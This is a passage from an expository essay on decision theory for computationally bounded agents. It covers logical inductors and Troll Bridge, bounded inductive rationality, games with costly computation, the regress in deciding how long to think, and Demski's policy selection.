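*Passing Troll Bridge* uses payoffs of 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying, and 0 for being blown up. It tries to block the argument at the third step, where the agent believes C because it has proved C. The essay does this by limiting how many shares each trader in the market can buy or sell at a time, so that a newly found proof no longer lets a small trader overwhelm everyone else.

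The market also includes a trader called the enforcer, which buys shares in "crossing pays off" whenever the price falls below 51 cents. As a result, the agent expects a payoff above 0.5 from crossing, so it crosses. The shares pay a dollar unless the agent was exploring, so the enforcer usually profits at its opponents' expense. If a proof of C did appear, the enforcer could outbid the traders that believed it, and the agent would still cross. "If C is provable, C is true" therefore no longer follows, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

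The essay also assumes, without proof, that the market learns about successful crossings as readily as it learns about explosions, and it relies on a conjecture that a rich gambler with the odds in its favour will very probably never fall behind a poorer opponent. The changed market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because traders can exploit it by making rapidly growing bets on settled statements, though the essay argues that it keeps all the good properties proved for the original. The essay calls the solution "horribly hacky" and says the right one should not need exploration.

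According to the essay, the argument against crossing probably does work for an ordinary logical inductor. A proof of C would let some trader make a huge bet that can't lose, and the agent would believe C. Christiano's rich trader could not prevent this.

### Testing hypotheses that promise more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use only the rewards the agent actually receives, without considering what reward an untaken action would have brought. Their agent faces a series of decisions. In each round, it chooses an option, estimates the option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also has a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that run within some time limit. Each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

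A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the total of the rewards received minus the rewards promised in these tests must fall without limit.

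In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent always takes 5 and estimates a reward of 0.5. If a hypothesis recommends 10 and promises 1 in every round, its promise always exceeds this estimate, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields the promised 1, so the total stays at 0. The agent then has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its own estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn 1 on average, which means taking 10 almost every time. A hypothesis that predicts a very low reward from taking 10 can't prevent this, because a low promise gives the agent no reason to reject a higher one.

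Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, hypotheses can bid up to the amount they own. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays the reward it promised, and keeps the reward the agent receives. Hypotheses that promise too much go broke. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimate does not stay above zero. A hypothesis influences the agent only by winning, and it then has to pay for any promise it fails to keep. The rich trader in Garrabrant's market lost nothing by making its false claim, because the agent never acted on it.

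The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. The extra factor can grow as slowly as one likes, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs it except in some trivial cases.

### What the tests guarantee

The main guarantee is that if the agent can quickly identify an option that yields at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, the agent's average reward will be at least that high in the long run. An agent facing Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor therefore learns to one-box.

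The guarantee covers the tests too, so the predictor has to foresee them. If it couldn't, just as Garrabrant's market couldn't foresee exploration, an agent that usually took 10 would get only about 6 from testing 5, and a hypothesis that predicted 104 for taking 5 would fail. But the auction doesn't need random choices, so a predictor with enough computing power can work out when a test will happen.

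Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss a choice that an ideal reasoner can't make consistently. The first option gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows all logical facts knows which option it will choose, and the other option is then always better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose the first option, because the second gives 0 every time the agent chooses it. Standard learning theory would compare the agent's reward with the 1 it could supposedly have had. By that measure, an agent that doesn't randomise can't avoid large regrets, however long it learns.

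Similar results hold for facts that the agent can't compute. If distant binary digits of pi look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent learns to assign a value of 1/2 to a ticket whose payout equals one of those digits. It accepts a sure payment instead of the ticket when the payment is more than 1/2.

Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. They can also settle close to mutual defection, because almost any outcome of a game is possible if it gives each player more than it could secure for itself. The theory guarantees only that neither player does worse than that amount in the long run.

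These results describe averages in the limit, so an agent can meet both conditions and still bet foolishly on digits of pi for any finite number of rounds. The agent also considers only the current reward, so the theory doesn't cover plans that give up reward early to gain more later. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether stronger conditions could make the agent's beliefs as coherent as a logical inductor's, and whether its behaviour in games settles into the usual equilibria. They conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build one of their agents, but they don't think rationality should require random actions.

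Troll Bridge isn't among their examples. An agent of this kind has no separate rule for exploring, so one would first have to decide what the troll reacts to. If the troll ignores tests, a hypothesis that recommends crossing and predicts a reward of 10 (scaled to fit between 0 and 1) proves accurate, and the agent learns to cross even if another hypothesis incorporates the Löb argument. If the troll blows up the bridge during every test, the prediction fails and the agent learns not to cross. It would still have to retest the bridge from time to time, for as long as some hypothesis kept predicting that it was safe.

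## When thinking has a price

Most of the cases so far treat computation as free up to some limit and impossible beyond it. In practice, a reasoner can often keep computing by spending more time, money or effort. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) quotes a difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. According to expected utility theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi should compute the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would lead to a paradox.

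When thinking reduces an agent's utility, some games no longer have an equilibrium. An agent that wants to think only for as long as is worthwhile also has to work out how long that is, which itself takes thought.

### Games between machines

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a one-player game in which the player is asked whether a random odd number is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. An odd number with 100 binary digits has about a 3% chance of being prime, so guessing "not prime" loses about $27 on average. The player should decline or compute the answer, and computing is better than declining only if it costs less than $1. Under standard game theory, which leaves out this cost, the player should compute the answer however long the number is.

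In Halpern and Pass's model, each player chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical version of a computer program. The machine takes the player's private information and some random bits, and outputs a move. It also has a complexity, which can stand for its running time, memory use, program length, or a combination of these. Payoffs depend on both the moves and the complexities. With two players, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of machines.

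Charging for memory can support cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, where players with unlimited computation always defect. Suppose mutual cooperation pays $3 each and defecting against a cooperator pays $5. A player who uses tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. This takes no memory, because each player receives the opponent's last move as input. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains $2 but requires memory to count the rounds. If a dollar loses 10% of its value with each round, the extra $2 in the last round of a 50-round game is worth about one cent at the start. A two-cent charge for memory is then enough to make tit for tat an equilibrium.

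### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1 from the loser, and a tie pays nothing. Without costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass charge a player 1 for a machine that always makes the same move and 2 for a machine that randomises. No pair of machines is then an equilibrium:

1. Suppose the first player's machine randomises. Its expected winnings are an average of what rock, paper and scissors would each win against the second player's machine, so at least one of these moves wins as much as the mixture.
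2. A machine that always makes that move costs 1 instead of 2, so the first player should switch to it. The same is true of the second player, so neither machine randomises in an equilibrium.
3. If both machines make fixed moves, at least one player isn't winning. That player can switch to the move that beats the opponent's, at no extra cost.

If both players start by randomising evenly, each has a net payoff of −2. One player can raise their payoff to −1 by always playing rock. The other can then get 0 by always playing paper, which gives the first player a reason to change to scissors, and so on without end.

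The same argument works for any charge on randomising, however small. But when both players randomise evenly, a player who switches to a fixed move gains only the amount of the charge. If the charge is one cent, each player is within a cent of the best possible result, and Halpern and Pass think such approximate equilibria can still be a useful guide to play.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when randomizing isn't itself penalized. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation are free, later steps are penalized, and the only source of randomness is a fair coin. A machine can toss the coin twice and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. After two tails, it starts again. This gives each move a probability of exactly a third, but the machine may need more than 10,000 steps. No machine can produce exact thirds and always finish within the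 limit, because T tosses have 2^T equally likely outcomes, and 2^T isn't divisible by three.

A machine that randomises exactly evenly therefore has a positive expected cost, whereas a fixed move is free, and against any opponent some fixed move wins at least as much. So neither player would use an exactly even machine in equilibrium. But some fixed move wins on average against any uneven machine, so both players would have to expect to win, which is impossible when one player's gain is the other's loss.

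The problem is tiny in this version. If a machine plays rock whenever 10,000 tosses fail to select a move, an opponent who always plays paper gains only 2^−10,000 per game on average. The problem would remain without a penalty for computation, since a strict limit of 10,000 tosses would also rule out an exact equilibrium. A fair die would solve it, because one throw can pick each move with probability exactly 1/3.

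### When an equilibrium exists

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if computation doesn't affect the players' payoffs, provided that there are finitely many inputs and moves and that a machine can compute the game's payoffs and probabilities. In some games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, but they show that there is always an equilibrium whose probabilities a machine can calculate to any desired accuracy. The machine can then choose its moves with exactly these probabilities by tossing a coin as many times as necessary, so the result relies on having no time limit.

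An equilibrium also exists if randomising is the only computation that doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Each player then picks at random from a finite set of machines that don't randomise, and loses payoff only for the machine picked. In rock-paper-scissors, an even mixture would reduce a player's payoff by 1, the same as always playing rock. Both players would have an expected net payoff of −1, and neither could gain by switching.

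The difficulty therefore disappears when computation doesn't reduce the players' payoffs. It remains whether the deductions for computation are the same for both players, as in the example, or apply to only one. If randomising reduces only the second player's payoff, that player still prefers a fixed move, the first player replies with the move that beats it, and the second player then wants to switch.

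### Choosing between chess programs

In the model of Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai, in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, costs do less damage. Their example is a computer chess match with a prize of $100,000. Each player can use program A, which costs $10,000, or the stronger program B, which costs $50,000. If both use A, white wins 55% of the time, and if both use B, white wins 51% of the time. The table gives expected winnings minus costs in thousands of dollars, with white's figure first:

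| | Black uses A | Black uses B |
|---|---|---|
| White uses A | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| White uses B | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

Program B raises white's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which is worth $38,000, but it costs an extra $40,000. It raises black's chance by 42 points, which is worth $42,000 and covers the extra cost. White therefore uses A and black uses B, and black wins 87% of the time, even though white has the advantage whenever both use the same program.

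So costs can change who wins, but they don't remove the equilibrium. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists in every finite two-player game whose payoffs before costs add up to a constant. Simple ways of learning, such as always making the best reply to the opponent's record so far, also still lead to equilibrium.

Their proof uses a modified game in which each player pays the cost of their program to the other player instead of to a seller. In the chess equilibrium, white would then get 13 − 10 + 50 = 53 and black would get 87 − 50 + 10 = 47. The payoffs always add up to the prize, so the standard theory of constant-sum games applies. White can't affect what black pays for a program, so receiving that payment doesn't change which program is better for white, and the same is true for black.

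The same imaginary payments would make the payoffs in Halpern and Pass's rock-paper-scissors add up to zero. The two models differ in how they charge for a mixed strategy. Ben-Sasson and colleagues charge the average cost of its parts, so a chess player who picks A or B with equal probability pays $30,000 on average. By this rule, an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors would cost 1. Halpern and Pass charge 2, which makes the mixture worth less than the average of its parts, something the standard theory doesn't allow.

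Which rule is more realistic depends on where the randomness comes from. People may find it hard to act unpredictably on the spot, and Halpern and Pass suggest that this is why professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often. But a mixture can also describe the opponent's uncertainty about a player whose move is fixed, in which case nobody has to randomise.

*Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2010) gives another reason to treat mixing as free. The party that chooses a strategy may have more computing power than the party that carries it out. In the paper's example, employers train salespeople and buyers, who follow their training when they meet. Longer training costs more, but an employer can randomise over training programmes without making any employee's job harder. Hernández and Solan find that when mixing is free, repeated games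 between finite automata still have a wide range of equilibrium payoffs, even with a small charge for each state.

### Deciding how long to think

None of these models includes a penalty for the computation a player uses to choose a machine. In Halpern and Pass's model, running a machine lowers a player's utility but working out which machine to run does not, and they assume that players already know how large the penalty is for every machine. Ben-Sasson and colleagues likewise assume that the players agree on how often each chess program would win. If choosing a machine also lowered a player's utility, the player would need to decide how much computation to spend on the choice.

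Mongin (2000), in *Does optimization imply rationality?*, states the problem in general terms. To optimise, an agent has to run an algorithm, which takes effort. To choose that algorithm optimally, it has to run another, and so on. Suppose someone compares job offers in pairs and keeps only the better one each time, or either one if they are equally good. This takes little memory, whereas finding every offer that ties for best takes more memory and more comparisons. Deciding whether the full list is worth the effort also takes effort.

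The regress is hard to dismiss as a small correction. *Cognitive Economics* describes choosing how long to think as almost always harder than the original decision, and credits Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, with emphasising the regress. In the game with prime numbers, a player deciding whether a test is worthwhile has to estimate how long it will take and how likely it is to change the answer.

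Suppose the original decision takes 10 cents' worth of thought and each higher-level decision takes at least as much. Ten levels then cost at least a dollar, which is the most the agent could gain by computing the answer instead of declining. If each level cost half as much as the one below, the total would never exceed 20 cents, but the agent still couldn't start, because each decision would depend on the one above it.

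People do stop deliberating at some point, and for Lin (2014) the problem is to explain what makes it rational to stop there. Mongin draws the stronger conclusion that optimising can fail to be rational. A rational agent uses its means well, and thought is one of them, so the effort of following a rule always counts against the rule.

### Lipman's fixed point

Economists often explain imperfect choices by saying that better ones take too much effort to find, and then assume that people choose the best procedure for making decisions. Lipman discusses the objection that if people can't choose actions perfectly, there is no clear reason to assume they choose procedures perfectly.

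In Lipman's example, an agent can take either $100 or a payment that is $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so it treats both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible. Thinking about the number means ruling out the impossible answer.

Lipman builds up a description of the agent's problem in levels:

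| Level | What the agent can do | What it is unsure about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the $100 or the other payment | Whether the number is prime |
| 1 | Also test the number first | How hard the test is, and whether its calculator can do it |
| 2 | Also look for a better test in a book | Whether the book will help |

Each level adds ways to investigate the doubts raised at the previous level, and those ways bring new doubts. The question is whether the process reaches a fixed point, where the list of options already includes every available way to investigate doubts about that list.

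In general, the finite levels aren't enough. A procedure could investigate a doubt from level 0, then one from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end. It draws on every finite level, so it doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore adds a level above all the finite ones and continues from there, numbering the levels with transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. He proves that a long enough sequence reaches a level where no new options appear.

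The proof needs a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, though the limit can be infinite. Without one, every way of dividing the possible states of the world into two groups would count as a computation, and Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are always more such divisions than states. The states are supposed to capture everything the agent is unsure about, including its own procedures, but there would be too many procedures for them to capture.

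Lipman, not the agent, works through these levels when building the model. The fixed point is a complete list of the agent's options and how good each one seems to the agent before it does any thinking. He argues that the agent must then choose the option that seems best, because nothing else could explain its choice. An economist can therefore say without contradiction that an agent of limited rationality chooses "optimally".

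This answers the criticism of economic models, but it gives the agent very little guidance. Lipman proves that a suitable description exists without showing how to construct it, and he takes the agent's first impressions as given, though they may be badly wrong. A random 500-digit number has only about a 1 in 1,150 chance of being prime, but an agent with a strong hunch that the number is prime will take the $100 without testing it, and this choice is optimal in Lipman's sense. A proof that some description of the agent fits its behaviour doesn't settle Mongin's question of whether optimising makes good use of thought.

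Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that same procedure, so some doubt remains even at the fixed point.

### Judging whole programs

Another reply is to stop asking the agent to justify its own thinking. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian published a theory of bounded optimality, which starts with a given computer, range of environments and measure of success. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for that computer would do better on average in those environments.

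Suppose that testing a number for primality costs $3. We can then compare three programs for the game that pays $2 for a correct answer and $1 for declining:

| Program | Net payoff |
|---|---|
| Declines at once | $1.00 |
| Spends 50 cents working out whether to test, then declines | $0.50 |
| Tests the number and answers correctly | −$1.00 |

The best of these programs declines at once. It doesn't need to work out first that testing would take too much computation to be worthwhile, because the time spent working that out would only lower its score. Unlike Lipman's fixed point, this standard also counts mistaken hunches against an agent, because it scores the program on its results rather than on its own estimate of its choices.

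As a standard, bounded optimality ends the regress. If only finitely many programs fit on the computer, one of them is at least as good as all the others, whether or not anyone identifies it. But a designer who wants to use that program has to find it. There are 2^1,000 candidates that are exactly 1,000 bits long, so the designer can't try them all and has to decide how long to search, which leads to the same regress. The employers in Hernández and Solan's example avoid it only because the model puts no limit on their own computation.

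Moving the problem to the designer can still be worthwhile. A program that costs $10,000 to design and makes a million decisions adds only one cent to the cost of each, so a designer can justify thinking much longer than an agent that works out each decision afresh. This helps little if an agent faces an unfamiliar decision only once and has no designer to consult. Halpern and Pass are exploring a model in which a player starts with a few machines that it understands and can give up some of its payoff to think of more. The player would stop when it believed it had enough good options, but it would need some way of forming that belief.

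Bounded optimality also doesn't restore the missing equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Against any particular opponent, some program does at least as well as every other. But if randomising carries an extra penalty, there is no pair of programs in which each is bounded-optimal against the other. A designer who found the best program against an opponent would need to replace it once the opponent's designer switched to the best program against it.

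### Free thought and the regress

If thinking took no time or resources, the agent would do all of it and never have to decide how much to do. Lipman makes the same point about a perfectly rational agent, which has no doubts about how much to think and so faces no regress. The limit on computation therefore creates the difficulty, and because only one agent is involved, there is no second agent whose limit could be made equal to it.

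If thinking takes time, an agent may have to decide when to stop even when thinking carries no penalty. For example, an agent searching for a proof that may not exist has to decide when to give up.

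## Choosing a policy before thinking further

An agent can decide early on how it will use the results of further thinking, including whether to ignore some of them, and then keep thinking. In 2017 Demski turned this idea into an algorithm called policy selection, for agents that use logical inductors. He called it a dirty hack, but one that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of. It responds to an obstacle Garrabrant had named earlier that year, that such agents have no way to be updateless about their own computations.

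### Exploration that others can foresee

Policy selection grew out of the problem that an agent can't learn from random exploration what happens when others expect its action. *Predictable Exploration* describes two difficulties with the obvious remedy, which is to explore on a schedule that anyone can work out. First, the agent can work out the schedule too, so it knows which action it will take and has no reliable estimate for the other actions. Second, other players can exploit the schedule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who knows that the agent is about to cooperate can safely defect, so the agent learns not to cooperate.

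To prevent this, the agent in the essay tries out policies instead of single actions. One example is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. With the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, an opponent who cooperates with probability p gets about 1 + 2p, so an opponent who understands NicerBot does best by always cooperating. But some opponents will treat NicerBot's probability as fixed and defect. A shrewder opponent might keep defecting until the agent switches to a more generous policy.

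The essay solves the other difficulty by having the agent choose at an earlier stage of the inductor. Another party that runs for 1,000 stages can predict exploration designed to be unpredictable to a market at stage 20. Stopping at stage 20 would make the agent less intelligent, so it chooses only a policy at that stage, and the policy then uses the beliefs of a much later stage.

A commenter reached the same conclusion from a different argument. Random exploration and the diagonal step both break the link between an agent's action and other people's predictions of it. Breaking the link helps in Matching Pennies, where a predictable player loses, but in Newcomb's problem the link is worth $1,000,000. An agent that selects its policy predictably can keep the link or break it, by selecting a policy that is easy or hard to predict.

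### How the algorithm works

Let n be the number of the decision problem that the agent faces, and let Pₙ be the inductor's prices after n stages. Let f be a slowly growing function, such as the logarithm of n. The agent then does the following:

1. It runs the inductor to stage m = f(n).
2. It uses the prices at that stage to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ as input and outputs an action.
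3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate, except in occasional exploration rounds, when it selects one at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the prices to the selected policy, and takes the action that the policy outputs.

In symbols, the agent selects the policy p that maximises

Eₘ[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p],

where Eₘ is the expected value according to the stage-m prices. The formula has x instead of n because n may be too large for the early market to have prices for statements about it. For example, if f is the base-2 logarithm rounded down, the agent gets 20 stages to select a policy for any problem numbered from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. It reasons about an unspecified problem in that range, which should do little harm because the policy can take the exact number into account later.

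The list of policies must keep growing so that it eventually includes the best one. If it grows too fast, many policies will have poor estimates, and the one with the highest estimate will probably be overrated. Demski proposes growing the list slowly enough for traders to detect this overrating and profit by betting against the leading policies.

A policy could be any program, even one that ignores Pₙ and does all the computation itself. But most of the useful ones seem to be simple, such as "take the action with the highest expected utility according to Pₙ".

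Choosing a policy at the early stage f(n) helps because the agent hasn't yet computed the prediction. By stage n it has, so it assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to the box being full, regardless of its own action. At stage f(n) it can still believe that the box will probably be full if it selects a one-boxing policy and empty if it selects a two-boxing one. Its exploration also gives it accurate experience of both policies, since the predictor can foresee the exploration.

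Demski draws a more general lesson about counterfactual reasoning. An outside observer can put different agents into a decision problem and compare the results. The agent inside the problem can't do this, but it can get something similar by going back to a stage before it had settled its own behaviour. Different stages give different answers, and Demski doesn't think any of them is uniquely correct.

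### Two inductors with unequal running times

In the proof-searching versions of agent-simulates-predictor, the agent has more computing power and the predictor has stronger axioms. This distinction is unnecessary for inductors, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems. Demski therefore describes each party by its running time alone. The agent runs to stage n and the predictor only to an earlier stage g(n), so the agent can compute exactly what the predictor will conclude, while the predictor has to estimate what the agent will do.

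Suppose n is a little over a million, g(n) is 1,000 and f(n) is 20. The predictor can't run the agent to the end, but it can run the first 20 stages and see which policy the agent selects. If that policy is to one-box whatever Pₙ turns out to be, the predictor needs no further information and fills the box. The agent later computes that the box is full but still one-boxes, because its policy doesn't depend on that result.

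Demski considers two predictors. One fills the box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. The other puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, up to $1,000,000. Suppose that the agent's policy is to one-box with probability q, using randomness that the predictor can't foresee, and that the predictor's confidence equals q. Against the 95% predictor, the expected payoff is

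$1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − q) if q is at least 0.95, and $1,000 × (1 − q) otherwise.

Against the proportional predictor, it is

$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q).

| How often the agent one-boxes | Payoff against the 95% predictor | Payoff against the proportional predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 95% of the time | $1,000,050 | $950,050 |
| 94% of the time | $60 | $940,060 |
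| Never | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The best policy against the 95% predictor is to one-box slightly more often than is needed to get the full box. This earns the agent almost $50 more on average than always one-boxing. Against the proportional predictor, each percentage point of two-boxing loses $10,000 and gains $10, so the best policy is always to one-box. An agent that simply maximised expected utility at stage n would two-box against both predictors and get $1,000.

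Policy selection also handles the case in which a digit of pi determines whether the box is full. At stage f(n) the agent doesn't know the digit, but it has no reason to think the digit depends on its policy, so it selects two-boxing. If someone offers a simple bet on a digit, the agent can select the policy of waiting for Pₙ and betting on the right answer. In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n).

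When the agent selects its policy matters more here than how much more powerful it is than the predictor. If the predictor runs for only 10 stages, the agent already knows the prediction when it selects a policy at stage 20, so it selects two-boxing and gets $1,000. If the predictor is as powerful as the agent, it can follow the first 20 stages, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The remedy would not work for an agent with unlimited computation that finished all its reasoning at once, because it would have no early stage at which to select a policy.

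### What the agent must not know yet

In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it arbitrary goals. The builder checks the code and runs the agent only if the builder can predict that it will plant flowers. Planting is a nuisance for the agent, but it would rather plant flowers than never have existed.

This is agent-simulates-predictor with the agent's existence in place of the money. If the agent doesn't yet know at stage f(n) that it exists, it chooses a policy of planting, and the builder runs the agent. But designers might well give an agent axioms about itself, or sensory data, from which it can infer that it exists. It would then know this even at a very early stage, so a slower f may not help.

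Policy selection also handles a form of blackmail. A blackmailer who reliably predicts the agent sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An agent that has received the letter may want to pay, because paying would be evidence that there has been no disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 1%, an agent with a policy of paying receives the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. An agent with a policy of refusing receives it only after a disaster and loses nothing to the blackmailer. Neither policy changes the chance of a disaster, so the agent chooses to refuse.

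### No principle for choosing the stage

The main weakness of policy selection is that nothing determines the function f. The agent must choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs, but before it learns information it would do better to ignore. Demski proves nothing about where this point lies and describes only what the agent will eventually learn to do.

An f that grows more slowly covers more cases, such as digits of pi that are easier to compute, but also delays the agent's learning. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent gets 20 stages to select a policy once n reaches about a million. If f(n) is the logarithm of that logarithm, the agent doesn't get 20 stages until n has more than 300,000 digits. No choice of f solves Troll Bridge, because any f that keeps growing eventually gives the agent enough time to find the proof that crossing is bad.

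Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for problems of this kind at the beginning and decide immediately what to do about them. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough for it to recognise such problems. He also thought that sorting information into what to use and what to ignore was too crude, and that the agent should decide how to respond to each piece.

Several years later, Richard Ngo asked why an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), couldn't decide how to use stage f(n). Demski preferred to look for a method that respects human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An agent that is too updateless might hand control to beings we don't think exist, while one that updates too readily might miss opportunities to cooperate.

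Martín Soto replied to Ngo that he and his colleagues had tried adding stages, but that the trade-off remains. An extra stage gives more protection from harmful knowledge, but it lets the agent's silliest beliefs influence everything that follows. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because the agent must take in enough information to avoid wild beliefs but not so much that it learns the prediction too soon. To choose the right amount, it would need either to have been lucky in its initial beliefs or to have already thought about the matter, which would mean it had already taken in the information.

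Soto's argument seems right about the general case, but it doesn't rule out an f that works well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. An agent that selects its policy at stage 20 can do well against any predictor that can follow those 20 stages, if its beliefs are good enough by then. Its designer would have to judge in advance how weak the predictors will be. Soto recommends studying human priors and the situations we actually face.

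Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier choice, and he doubts that policy selection can provide this. He does think it likely that a selected policy wouldn't want to replace itself with another that runs equally fast, since it could use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do and then do that. He also expects games between agents that select policies this way to change dramatically if they use different functions f. The agent that selects later can predict the other's policy, which could restart the race to commit.

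### Why proof search may offer no suitable moment

Demski doubts that a proof-searching agent can use the same method. In the comments on *Predictable Exploration*, he describes a predictor that has time T1 to search for a proof that the agent one-boxes. The predictor uses Peano arithmetic (PA) with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, and it fills the box only if it finds a proof. The agent uses PA alone and has a much longer time, T2.

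Suppose first that the agent stops at a time T0, far shorter than T1 but long enough to find some interesting proofs. It can reason that if it one-boxes, there is a short proof that it does so, the predictor will find this proof, and the box will be full. It only has to make sure the proof exists, so it doesn't need to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound. It finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000.

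An agent that always stopped at T0 would do badly on problems that need more thought. It should therefore stop early only when this is useful, by reasoning as follows: "If I one-box now, the predictor can prove it and I get $1,000,000. If I wait, the predictor won't be able to prove what I do, and I'll get at most the smaller prize." To prove this, the agent needs a moment at which two conditions hold:

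- It is early enough that the agent can prove that the predictor would still be able to follow its decision.
- It is late enough that the agent can check that the predictor reaches no false conclusions within T1. Otherwise, the agent can't rule out getting the money from both boxes.

Demski thinks such a moment is very unlikely to exist. An inductor is more likely to succeed, because it can learn to trust the predictor without proving that the predictor is right.

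### The bounded form of Löb's theorem

His doubt rests on the version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose that f is a computable function that grows fast enough. (This f sets a limit on proof length and has nothing to do with the f in policy selection.) If a proof system can prove

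for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold beyond which it can prove p(k) for every k.

Proving that a proof exists can take more symbols than writing the proof out, and the greater the increase, the faster f must grow. Critch expects the length to increase by only a constant factor in practical systems. In that case, f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of the number of digits in k, which even the square root of k does.

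The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ(k) be "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k) is true", where g grows faster than the number of digits in k but sufficiently slower than f. For large enough k:

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can prove that this proof exists, and combining the two proofs gives a proof of p(k) that is shorter than f(k).
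2. By the assumption of the theorem, p(k) is then true.
3. The first two steps together establish ψ(k). They work for every large k at once, so the system can prove all these cases with a single proof of fixed length.
4. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, the system only has to add a few lines and write out the digits of k. The result is shorter than g(k).
5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

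Let p(k) be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. If PA could prove in general that its proofs of limited length never establish this falsehood, the theorem would let it prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove in general that limited searches are trustworthy, and Demski's agent has to check the particular limit T1. The proof for T1 gets longer as T1 grows, so the predictor may have stopped following the agent by the time the agent finds it. This makes the doubt plausible but doesn't confirm it, since the theorem doesn't give the length of the shortest proof for each limit.

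Critch developed the theorem to study cooperation. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with large limits would do against each other, and they all got it wrong at first, as he had. Most people expect each program to wait for the other until its search runs out and then defect, but the two programs cooperate. Critch extends this result to programs with different code and different limits, provided that each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Each program's limit also has to increase with the length of the other's code.

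### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, an earlier approach for agents with logical inductors, solves agent-simulates-predictor in a different way. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent that has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models called embedders. An embedder is a function that takes a strategy and returns the payoff that the strategy would get. The agent makes each decision as follows:

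1. It puts its own program into each embedder and discards any whose predicted payoff differs too much from the payoff that it expects to get in reality.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much it could get by choosing the best strategy.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and uses the best strategy according to that embedder.

If the payoff is disappointing, the embedder is less likely to pass the test next time. In agent-simulates-predictor, the correct embedder puts the strategy into both the predictor's calculation and the agent's choice. "Always one-box" then yields $1,000,000 and "always two-box" yields $1,000. An agent that learns to use this embedder will one-box without needing to explore.

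This method handles agent-simulates-predictor without an early stage, but it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. One of the theory's inventors suggested using a little computation to choose which agent to imitate and much more to run that agent. This amounts to policy selection, and the inventor acknowledged that there is no standard way to decide how much computation to use for the choice.

The agent's optimism also causes problems. With infinitely many embedders, the agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be an embedder in which the shocks end next time and rewards follow forever. The theory also treats each decision separately and doesn't naturally cover plans with several steps.

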